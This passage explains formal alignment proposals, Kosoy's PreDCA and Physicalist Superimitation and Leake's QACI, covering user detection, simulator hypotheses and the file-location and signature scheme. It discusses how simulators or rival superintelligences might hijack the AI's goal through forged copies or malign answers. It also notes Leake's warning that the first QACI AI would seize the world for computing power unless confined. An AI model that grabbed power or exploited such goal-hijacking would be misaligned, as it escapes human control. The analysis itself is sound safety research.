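The protocol as first stated serves every human precursor, including people who died long ago. Kosoy uses the speed and tightness of the connection between the AI and other agents to pick out the current user.

The AI considers what would happen if it took a random action at some moment, and measures how much another agent's later observations would reveal about that action. This quantity is called mutual information. If the AI displays one of 1,024 equally likely words and Ana reads the word correctly, her observations contain 10 bits of information about the AI's action. A cat that notices only whether the screen flickered may get a small fraction of a bit.

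With such measurements, the AI can map which moments in an agent's life the AI could have influenced, and which could have influenced the AI by a later time t. Kosoy calls these regions causal cones, after the light cones that physicists use to show where light can travel. An agent in both regions can receive something from the AI and answer it by time t. Ana may do this within seconds. If her sister hears about the AI only in the evening, the round trip through her takes hours, and one through a planet four light-years away takes at least eight years.

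The user is roughly the precursor with the shortest loop. But the AI can't detect every nerve signal in Ana's brain, so information flows less completely from her to it than from it to her. Kosoy therefore suggests setting a time t by which only the user should have been able to reply, then choosing the agent with the highest mutual information in the interval ending at t.

A chip in the monitor receives the AI's words before Ana does and passes them on more accurately, so the protocol has to exclude it by requiring a minimum degree of agency. If this works, it also excludes the memory cell that stores Ana's answer. That cell had by far the shortest extraction rule under the universal prior. The threshold has to be set carefully, though, since *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns in a footnote that the room mustn't contain other agents, and compares the possible result to the film *The Fly*,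 in which a scientist's body merges with an insect's.

Even when the AI has found the right body, it must decide where to draw the boundary between Ana and her environment. Her inputs might be light on the retina or signals entering the cortex, and her inner monologue might count as both input and output. The protocol selects the version of Ana that scores highest as an agent, but nobody knows which version that would be for a human.

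### Ana in an ordinary universe and in a simulation

Suppose the AI considers two hypotheses. In the first, Ana and the AI inhabit an ordinary universe with our physics. In the second, inhabitants of another universe simulate the whole scene. The table shows how the protocol should treat several agents in these universes.

| Agent | How it could have prevented the AI | How the AI should classify it | Loop with the AI |
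|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | By never switching it on | Human, and the user | Seconds |
| Ana's sister | By calling her away that morning | Human | Hours |
| Ana's cat | By chewing the cable | Irrelevant | Seconds, but with little information |
| Aliens four light-years away | By invading the Earth long ago | Irrelevant | At least eight years |
| Simulators, in the second hypothesis only | By ending the simulation | Malign | Whatever they arrange |

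Under the first hypothesis, the AI keeps Ana as its user and infers her goals. Under the second, the bridge transform reveals Ana's program and the simulators' programs. The simulators are precursors and aren't human, so the AI discards this hypothesis before it can affect any decision.

The table also shows why classifying the agents is difficult. The aliens in the first hypothesis are not humans, animals or earlier AIs, so applying the second step literally would discard the ordinary universe along with the simulation. Kosoy wants a classifier that treats such distant agents as irrelevant and simulators as malign. It might use the measure of agency, a rough model of the human brain drawn from neuroscience, and knowledge of other AIs. Kosoy has no concrete plan for building it, because that requires knowledge from outside computer science.

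The filter would also fail to exclude simulators who counted as human, though the AI might still choose Ana as the user because her loop is tighter. If our universe really were a simulation run by strange beings, the AI would reject the true hypothesis.

Discarding the simulation matters less for inferring Ana's goals than for predicting what the AI's actions will do. In this theory a person is a program, and a faithful simulation of Ana runs the same program, so the AI would infer the same wishes. The simulators could still ruin the outcome by misleading the AI about the consequences of its plans.

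### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy later proposed that the AI might be safe without any filter. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same prior can't disagree about a probability if their opinions are common knowledge. Kosoy conjectured a similar result for physicalist agents: the beliefs of two such agents should converge if they inhabit the same universe, each see what the other sees, occupy no privileged place in that universe and start from similar priors. They may also need similar utility functions. The convergence should hold however hard it is to translate one agent's point of view into the other's.

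No such result can hold for Cartesian agents, because each has a prior about its own percepts, so the AI in the dispute with aliens could believe it was in a simulation while the farmer reasonably believed the opposite. But if both are physicalists and the AI observes the farmer closely, a simulation that convinces the AI must also run the farmer's program. The farmer then has as much reason as the AI to take that universe seriously.

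If the conjecture holds for Ana and her AI, every hypothesis the AI settles on will contain Ana, closely connected to the AI and identifiable as its user. Ana would also accept those hypotheses if she had the same evidence and reasoned better. A malign hypothesis could succeed only if she ought to believe it too, and even then the pointer would lead to her.

The conjecture remains unproved, and several of its conditions are doubtful. The AI starts from a prior that its designers wrote, while Ana's comes from evolution and experience. It also isn't clear that she is a physicalist agent. Kosoy observes that people took centuries to stop thinking of the human mind as metaphysically special. If the agents need similar utility functions, the argument may be circular, since the AI would have to share Ana's goals before the theorem could guarantee that it adopts them. Kosoy hopes mathematicians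 can resolve this circularity, as they have resolved others in the study of programs that reason about one another.

### Simulators who meet the threshold

The researcher Martín Soto questioned whether user detection could withstand determined simulators, who might change the simulated world so that they have a tight loop with the AI and Ana no longer does. For example, if the AI accepts as a user anyone who can reply within ten seconds, the simulators would make Ana's replies take longer than that and their own take less.

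Kosoy answered that the simulation must reproduce everything the AI sees, or the data will rule it out. If the AI sees Ana respond to its words after two seconds, the simulators have to compute her response to the AI and the AI's response to her in turn. They can't loosen that feedback loop without changing what the AI observes.

Soto replied that this is strictly true only when the AI knows every detail of its surroundings. Where the AI is still uncertain, for instance about parts of Ana's brain, simulators could introduce microscopic changes that delay the information. Kosoy answered that a slight delay would leave Ana inside the threshold. In the example, simulators who could hide a delay of a tenth of a second would still be almost eight seconds short.

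This answer keeps Ana among the candidates but doesn't exclude the simulators, which is one reason the protocol may still need a filter. Kosoy was more concerned that the simulators might include only a crude imitation of Ana, good enough to fool the AI's sensors but too simple to count as an agent. The AI would then find no Ana to serve. One could extend the definition of an agent to include such imitations. Or there may be no problem, because any imitation good enough to fool the AI might have to be an agent with nearly the same goals as Ana. Deciding between these possibilities will probably take more mathematics.

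Soto also thought there were too many possible attacks for any human-made procedure to remove them all. Kosoy compared the situation to cryptography, where some protocols are secure against every attack in a vast space, provided their assumptions hold. The comparison is a good reason not to conclude that a defence is impossible, but PreDCA has only an informal argument, whereas cryptographers have proofs from stated assumptions.

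Another objection was that a real AI might use complicated shortcuts to find good hypotheses, and a program with its own aims could develop inside those shortcuts. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that provably, or at least conjecturally, converges to the correct hypothesis. The problem hardly arises with unlimited computing power, because the AI can check every hypothesis with a procedure too simple to contain such a program.

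### Why more computation was always better

Under the original theory, an agent can't consider a universe worse for running more programs if everything else stays the same. Kosoy and Appel call this strange restriction on the agent's values the monotonicity principle. Kosoy illustrates it with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The agent must rank having both experiences at least as high as having either one alone, and having either one alone at least as high as having neither.

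The restriction follows from the bridge transform, which sets no upper limit on which programs are running. Under every hypothesis, any program might be running unnoticed, and the AI judges plans by the worst case. Suppose Ana wants there to be no torture. In the worst case, torture goes on whatever the AI does, so preventing it never improves the worst case, and the AI ignores that part of her values.

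The principle implies that the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome and that creating a separate world full of misery can never make things worse, which conflicts with what most people believe. Kosoy and Appel considered several responses. Humans might not be perfect physicalists, or the formalism might be wrong. People who think some fates are worse than death might be expressing doubt about whether death is really the end. Kosoy and Appel also considered accepting the principle. In a later review, Kosoy called the principle the strongest objection to the theory and said that every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange.

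One of Kosoy's proposed solutions treats Ana as a Cartesian agent and has the AI adopt her privileged viewpoint. Each hypothesis would include a rule for reading her actions and observations from the physical state, and the AI's goal could be any function of her history. This rule is a bridge, so it again adds to the length of each hypothesis, but the bridge is now for Ana instead of the AI. The AI might then come to believe in a simulation because Ana's bridge is shorter there. Kosoy doesn't consider this a failure of alignment, since Ana's own prior would favour the same simulation. Ana might disagree if she had never reasoned that way and saw the AI act on that reasoning.

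Kosoy eventually found a less awkward solution, and Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents the revised theory. The revision replaces the requirement that any program might be running with two weaker conditions. If the output of one program determines whether another runs, the first must run too, and logically equivalent programs must run together. A new version of the bridge transform assumes that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis gives a reason why it must.

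The AI can now represent Ana's wish that there be no torture, and it can prefer an empty universe to a terrible one. Part of the old asymmetry remains in what the AI can learn. Kosoy expects that an agent can become confident that a program is running, but not that it isn't. Ana's AI might therefore know how much she dislikes torture but never be sure that it has prevented all of it.

### Physicalist Superimitation

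In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy reworked PreDCA and renamed it Physicalist Superimitation. An AI that superimitates someone pursues the same goals as that person but much more effectively, mainly because it can compute more. Under each hypothesis, the AI identifies all the agents and then the user. It discards the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one, and otherwise infers the user's utility function. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, evaluating each hypothesis with its own user's utility function.

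The explicit test for malign precursors is gone, and protection against simulators now depends mainly on the agreement conjecture. Kosoy also suggests an optional final stage in which the possible users, each with their own beliefs and goals, bargain over the policy. If they don't agree, the AI uses the policy it had already chosen.

Success means that the AI maximises Ana's utility as judged by the beliefs she starts from. An AI that begins with those beliefs and sees more evidence than she does can still reach better conclusions than hers.

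Inferring goals is as uncertain as before. Kosoy disputes Mindermann and Armstrong's conclusion and argues that behaviour can reveal a utility function if the agent is capable enough. To support this, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* conjectured that any two utility functions that share an ideal policy must be nearly equivalent. According to a later note on the page, the conjecture is false as stated, although other versions might be true. Even a correct version would apply most clearly to perfect agents, whom nobody could improve on. For someone like Ana, errors in the inferred goal could outweigh the benefit of pursuing it more effectively.

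In 2023 Kosoy described the protocol as an informal model. The plan was to complete the theory of agents first, then formalise the protocol under unrealistic assumptions and gradually make them more realistic. Kosoy has since renamed the underlying theory Formal Computational Realism, which is closer to the terminology of academic philosophy, and the protocol is now called Computational Superimitation to match.

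Work on the protocol itself has been limited. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's undated appeal for money to hire a third researcher, describes a group of two, Kosoy and Appel, and calls Physicalist Superimitation one candidate approach. The group mainly studies how learners exploit the fact that the world is built from parts, how agents reason about their own thinking, and how several agents interact. Kosoy hopes that some descendant of the protocol will one day guide a superintelligent AI, but only after much more theory and tests on small models. Even then, Kosoy would go ahead only once further waiting was infeasible because other projects were about to build an unaligned superintelligent AI and refused to pause.

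## Locating a file and questioning people in counterfactual worlds (2022–2023)

Kosoy's protocol finds Ana among the programs that a universe runs. Tamsin Leake, co-founder of the European research nonprofit Orthogonal, proposed locating something much simpler, a long random file on Ana's computer. The AI's goal would depend on what Ana would have written if the file had contained a question instead. Leake calls the scheme QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval. A counterfactual world differs from the real world in some chosen respect, here the contents of the file.

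A file is an easier target than a diamond or a brain because the designers know every bit of it. In the discussion of *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, a defender of QACI argues that even making diamonds is harder, since it requires a definition of "diamond" that survives any surprise in physics. QACI avoids such definitions, but it gives Ana complete power over the goal. If she asked for diamonds, the AI would make them.

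### A week that never happens

The plan goes like this:

1. The designers generate a long random file, q, on Ana's computer, and she looks at it immediately.
2. If she saw a readable question, she would spend up to a week on it and save her answer in an agreed format.
3. In fact she sees noise, so she answers nothing, and the designers later launch the AI.
4. The AI's goal refers to worlds in which the file held a question q′ instead, such as "return a good scoring of actions", and to the answers Ana saves there.

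Leake compares this to letting Ana send messages to her past self at one fixed moment. As in Kosoy's protocol, the AI has no stored verdict to falsify, and it can't manipulate Ana during that week because the week comes before its launch.

Her answer is a formula that gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1. The AI looks for the action with the best score, outputs it and stops. That action might be a computer command that builds a better AI. In a companion dialogue, Leake warns that the first AI would take over the world to get more computing power if it could, so the designers would have to confine it until it gave its output.

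Ana may need more than a week to settle the future, so her formula can put a new question into the same file. Another version of her then starts the week with the previous version's notes. The chain can be as long as she likes, which gives her the kind of hypothetical deliberation that Christiano wanted, without a separate model of her. If one week in 10,000 goes wrong by accident, a chain of 10,000 weeks has a 63% chance of at least one failure. Ana could reduce this risk by running several chains in parallel and letting later versions compare the results.

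### Weights for universes and moments

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (2023), write all this as a single mathematical expression. A hypothesis is an input tape for a universal quantum computer that determines a universe's laws and starting state. Its weight is proportional to 1/(N + 1)², where N is the tape read as a binary number. Each extra bit roughly doubles N and so divides the weight by about four, whereas the universal prior would halve it.

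Every moment in a universe's history also has a weight. A state that the computer reaches after n steps gets a weight proportional to 1/(n + 1)², multiplied by the quantum weight of its branch. Halving the weight at every step instead would leave almost nothing for late moments like ours. If our universe has taken 10^120 steps, the quadratic rule reduces the weight of the present moment by about 797 bits, while halving would reduce it by 10^120 bits.

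### Extracting and replacing the file

The location function searches for the file with pairs of programs. The extracting program f takes the complete state ω of a universe and returns two things, the file b and a string τ that records everything else. The replacing program g takes τ and any string b′ of the same length as b, and returns a complete state ω′ in which b′ has taken the file's place. A pair qualifies only if f recovers exactly what g put in:

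f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ) for every possible b′

Leake and Persson then weigh each qualifying pair. In simplified notation, the weight is

W(f, g) = K⁻(f, g) × δ(ω) × average of [S(ω, ω′) / (R_f + R_g)]

The average runs over all possible strings b′, and the terms are

- K⁻(f, g), the simplicity of the pair, which falls as its description gets longer. Information that f and g both use counts only once.
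- δ(ω), the weight of the moment at which f finds the file.
- S(ω, ω′), the similarity of pasts, which is high if the real state and the altered state could have grown out of the same earlier states.
- R_f and R_g, the number of steps the programs take to run on the altered state and the replacement string.

The string τ can be as long as necessary without penalty. Searches for different files can also share background information, such as how to read the memory of Ana's laptop from the underlying physics. Each search then needs to add only a date and a range of memory.

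The sum of W over all pairs measures how much a universe contains the file. The sum is close to zero for a universe without the file, so the file can be used to pick out our world.

Similarity of pasts depends on chance, because an altered state scores above zero only if the universe actually reaches it. In a deterministic universe, Ana's file could never have held anything else, so a clean replacement would score no higher than a botched one. In a quantum universe, quantum coin tosses can fill the file with every possible string, each in its own branch, and these branches share their history up to the tosses.

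Leake and Persson sketch a formula for comparing pasts that adds up paths from the beginning of the universe to an earlier state, and longer paths from the beginning to a later one. The formula doesn't require the longer paths to pass through the earlier state, so a moment in a branch where mammals never evolved can count as part of Ana's past. A stricter formula could presumably fix this.

### An eight-bit example

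Suppose the whole world is a row of 24 cells, each containing 0 or 1. Coin tosses have just filled cells 1 to 8 with the string 10110010, which is Ana's file. The other 16 cells contain the rest of the world.

The plain pair reads cells 1 to 8 and changes only those cells when replacing the file. The mirroring pair does the same if the new string starts with 1. If the string starts with 0, g also reverses the order of the other 16 cells, and f reverses them back before returning τ. Both pairs pass the test because f always recovers what g put in, but the mirroring pair corrupts half of the altered worlds.

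All the numbers in this table are invented, and the example halves a pair's weight for each extra bit.

| | Plain pair | Mirroring pair |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 bits | 26 bits |
| Running time (f and g together) | 20 steps | 40 steps |
| Similarity of pasts if b′ starts with 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Similarity of pasts if b′ starts with 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Average similarity | 0.1 | 0.0505 |

Both pairs locate the file at the same moment, so δ(ω) cancels. The plain pair gains a factor of 64 from its length, 2 from its running time and nearly 2 from similarity, so it has about 253 times the weight of the mirroring pair.

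Similarity contributes little here, even though half of the mirroring pair's replacements go wrong. A pair that reversed the other cells for only one of the 256 strings would lose less than half a percent of its average similarity. A real file would have billions of bits, and the designers' question is only one of the possible strings. A pair that failed only on that string would lose practically no similarity, so the designers would have to rely on the extra bits that such an exception adds to the programs.

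The toy world also shows why the file has to be long. A program could read cells 9 to 16 and flip whichever bits differ from 10110010. The list of bits to flip, or mask, takes only eight bits, so this pair might have 1/256 of the plain pair's weight. Its replacements would go into cells 9 to 16, so Ana would never see the question. The row has 16 such stretches besides Ana's file, which together could have about 6% of the plain pair's weight. With a random file of two billion bits, the mask would take two billion bits, and such pairs would have negligible weight.

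### Two observation files

Leake and Persson add two very large observation files, μ₁ and μ₂, to tie the search more closely to our world. The designers produce μ₁ before Ana's random file, and μ₂ after it but before they launch the AI. Both might contain a full explanation of QACI, the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet, and a language model.

The search first locates μ₁ in the history of a universe. It then looks for both μ₂ and q in the future of that moment, and accepts them only if

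F(q, μ₂) > F(μ₂, q)

where F(x, y) measures how far the state containing y lies in the future of the state containing x. The random file must therefore come before the second observation, which in turn comes before the AI. Without this rule, the search might settle on a copy of the file that the AI had made, in surroundings the AI controlled.

Leake rejects letting the programs consult the observation files without a complexity penalty, because a program could then output the observations without locating them anywhere in the world.

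### Signed answers

Ana's answer is harder to locate than the random file, because the designers don't know what it will say. If any string could count as an answer, the search would return whatever was easiest to find. Ana therefore has to put a signature in front of her answer π:

Sign(π, q′) = H(π ‖ q′) ‖ π

The symbol ‖ joins two strings, and H is a cryptographic hash whose outputs all have the same length. Leake and Persson suggest a length of 2^31 bits, about 268 megabytes. A string of that length would practically never arise by accident. Because the question is part of the input to H, an answer to one question can't be mistaken for an answer to another.

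H has to be feasible for people to compute, but too computationally demanding for the AI and for the programs f and g. Otherwise, the mask from the toy world would become useful again. A mask of two billion random bits has no short description, but the signature of a short formula does, because a program can generate it by computing H. A program could contain its own formula, compute the signature and use the result as a mask that turns blank memory into a signed answer. The AI would then maximise some simple formula that nobody had written.

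Dividing a pair's weight by its running time is only a mild penalty. Suppose H takes 2^80 steps. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would need two weeks to compute it, which is longer than Ana has, yet the cheating programs would lose only about 80 bits. Ana's real answer is penalized too, because it arrives days later than blank memory and loses two bits each time the number of steps doubles.

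Leake and Persson suggest that H might require a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to ordinary computers. This could also stop the cheating programs, since f and g are ordinary programs. If an ordinary computer needed 2^5,000 steps for a calculation that Ana's quantum computer finished in an hour, cheating would carry a 5,000-bit penalty. But the quantum requirement wouldn't stop an AI with unlimited computing power from forging signatures. Leake also considers dropping the hash and requiring f and g to be agents that try to find the file in the intended way, which would need a formal definition of such agents.

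### Formulas that refer to the procedure

Long deliberation requires Ana's formula to call the procedure that is evaluating it. Cleo Nardo, who writes about AI safety, objected that this can't work in general. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive formal language can define truth for its own sentences. Suppose Ana always answered "1 minus whatever score this procedure gives". If the procedure gave an action 0.3, her formula would give it 0.7, so the only consistent score would be 0.5. If she instead answered "1 if the score is 0, and otherwise 0", no score would be consistent.

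Nardo's remedy is to define a separate version of the procedure for each ordinal, a kind of number that continues past the whole numbers. Each version could call only versions with lower ordinals. Any descending series of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, so every chain of weeks would end too. Ana could still deliberate for a very long time, but she would have to choose a starting ordinal.

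### When the replacement yields garbage

The search can fail without anyone trying to subvert it. Leake calls such errors naive mislocations. For instance, g might overwrite part of the operating system along with the file, so the computer crashes and Ana never reads the question. Or f might read the right part of the disk in the real world but return nonsense in an altered one.

Leake hopes that these errors will mostly cancel out, leaving Ana's formula, because an action's final score is an average over all the scoring formulas that the search returns. That seems reasonable if the errors are unrelated, but short formulas are easier to produce by accident than long ones, and they may share a bias. A formula that gives every action the same score does no harm, while one that scores longer commands higher would consistently push the AI toward them.

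An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, proposes some precautions. The AI would limit every score to a fixed range, so that a stray formula couldn't dominate the average by returning an enormous number. Ana could also compare actions in pairs. If she preferred the same action regardless of which was listed first, her preference would probably be real and not an accident of how the machine encoded her answer.

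The 2023 version makes one kind of noise worse. For each location of the question, it scales up the weights of the answers until they add up to 1. Leake and Persson do this so that Ana's answer won't count for less just because it is hard to find. But suppose the correct location has 90% of the weight and a botched one has 10%. In the botched worlds nobody answers, and a few accidental matches have a total weight of 2^(−1,000). After scaling, those matches determine 10% of the final score.

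### Hijacking by easily found copies

The greater danger is that an agent deliberately makes the search find the wrong thing. Leake mainly expects this from alien superintelligences and from AIs on Earth, including ones that QACI produces. An AI that wanted an easy goal could fill its part of the universe with copies of Ana's file, each followed by a signed formula that is trivial to satisfy. If the search treated all copies alike, Ana's original would be one among trillions.

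The earliest-match rule is meant to prevent this. For each pair of programs, the location function keeps only the states with the highest weight among those where f finds the file. Weights fall with time, so these should usually be the earliest. If a program finds Ana's file on Monday and a trillion copies a year later, the rule keeps Monday's. Likewise, if a program could read both Ana's answer and later forgeries, the rule should keep her answer.

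However, the rule compares only copies that the same pair of programs can find. Suppose the shortest pair that finds Ana's disk takes 500 bits. An attacker builds a beacon so conspicuous that a 200-bit pair can find it. That pair would never have found the disk, so the beacon is its earliest match. If the beacon appears after a thousand times as many steps as Ana's file, it loses 20 bits for being late but is still 280 bits ahead. These numbers are invented, but Christiano expected simulators to have this kind of advantage.

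The rule about the order of files doesn't solve this either. An attacker with copies of all three could stage them in the right order, first μ₁, then q, then μ₂. Only the weights for simplicity and time would then favour the originals.

Even for a single pair, the earliest state may not have the highest weight. Leake notes that the rule relies on earlier states having more weight, but a state's weight also includes the quantum weight of its branch. A state that comes a thousand times as late loses 20 bits, but it still has more weight if its branch required 21 fewer coin tosses to come out a particular way.

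Quantum branching might also let distant aliens copy a file they had never seen. They could fill a memory by tossing quantum coins, and in one branch they would get exactly Ana's file. That branch would have a weight of only about 2^(−n) for a file of n bits. But if Ana's own file came from quantum coin tosses, her branch's weight shrinks by the same factor, so making the file longer gives her no advantage. The observation files might help if human history needed fewer chance events to produce Wikipedia than the aliens would need coin tosses to reproduce it. Leake asks for someone who knows more physics to examine whether aliens could forge any file this way.

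Another concern is that, during the week Ana spends on a question, someone else in that counterfactual world might launch an unaligned superintelligence, which could compute the signature and save an answer before she does. The earliest-match rule would then favour the superintelligence's answer. Leake thinks this is avoidable if each step is short, but Ana would need many steps, and each would carry some risk.

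Nardo objects to averaging for a similar reason. Suppose hypotheses with malign answers have 5% of the weight, which Nardo considers a conservative figure. The malign formulas can all give one action a score of 1 and everything else 0. That action then gets the highest average score whenever honest formulas rate it within about 0.05 of their top-rated action. Among all the programs an AI might run, many could look almost ideal to Ana and also contain something the attackers want.

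Nardo suggests picking one hypothesis at random and following only its formula. That would give a 95% chance of an entirely benign goal and a 5% chance of a malign one, and Nardo isn't sure it would be safer. Leake prefers to keep all the hypotheses until the AI chooses an action, because this accounts for the uncertainty about which world Ana is in. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average with Rose bargaining, which is meant to make threats between the parties less effective. It might reduce what attackers could extort, but they would still have a share of the outcome.

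### QACI after 2023

In *Orthogonal*, the announcement of the nonprofit, Leake described QACI as its foremost project and expected significant progress within months to years. In later comments, Leake outlined a successor, QACI 2, which would drop the random file and identify the user as whatever is interacting with the computer that runs the AI. This method resembles Kosoy's search for the agent in closest contact with the AI, and it would also have to distinguish Ana from her keyboard and monitor.

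Leake has since written that another scheme, ESP, supersedes QACI 2, and lists QACI and ESP as Orthogonal's notable attempts. Both aim to define mathematically a "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Both do this for one person or a small group, which Leake thinks is enough if the people chosen want everyone's values to count. The designers would then have to find someone sensible whose values would survive a very long deliberation, which Leake considers a much smaller problem than defining human values directly.
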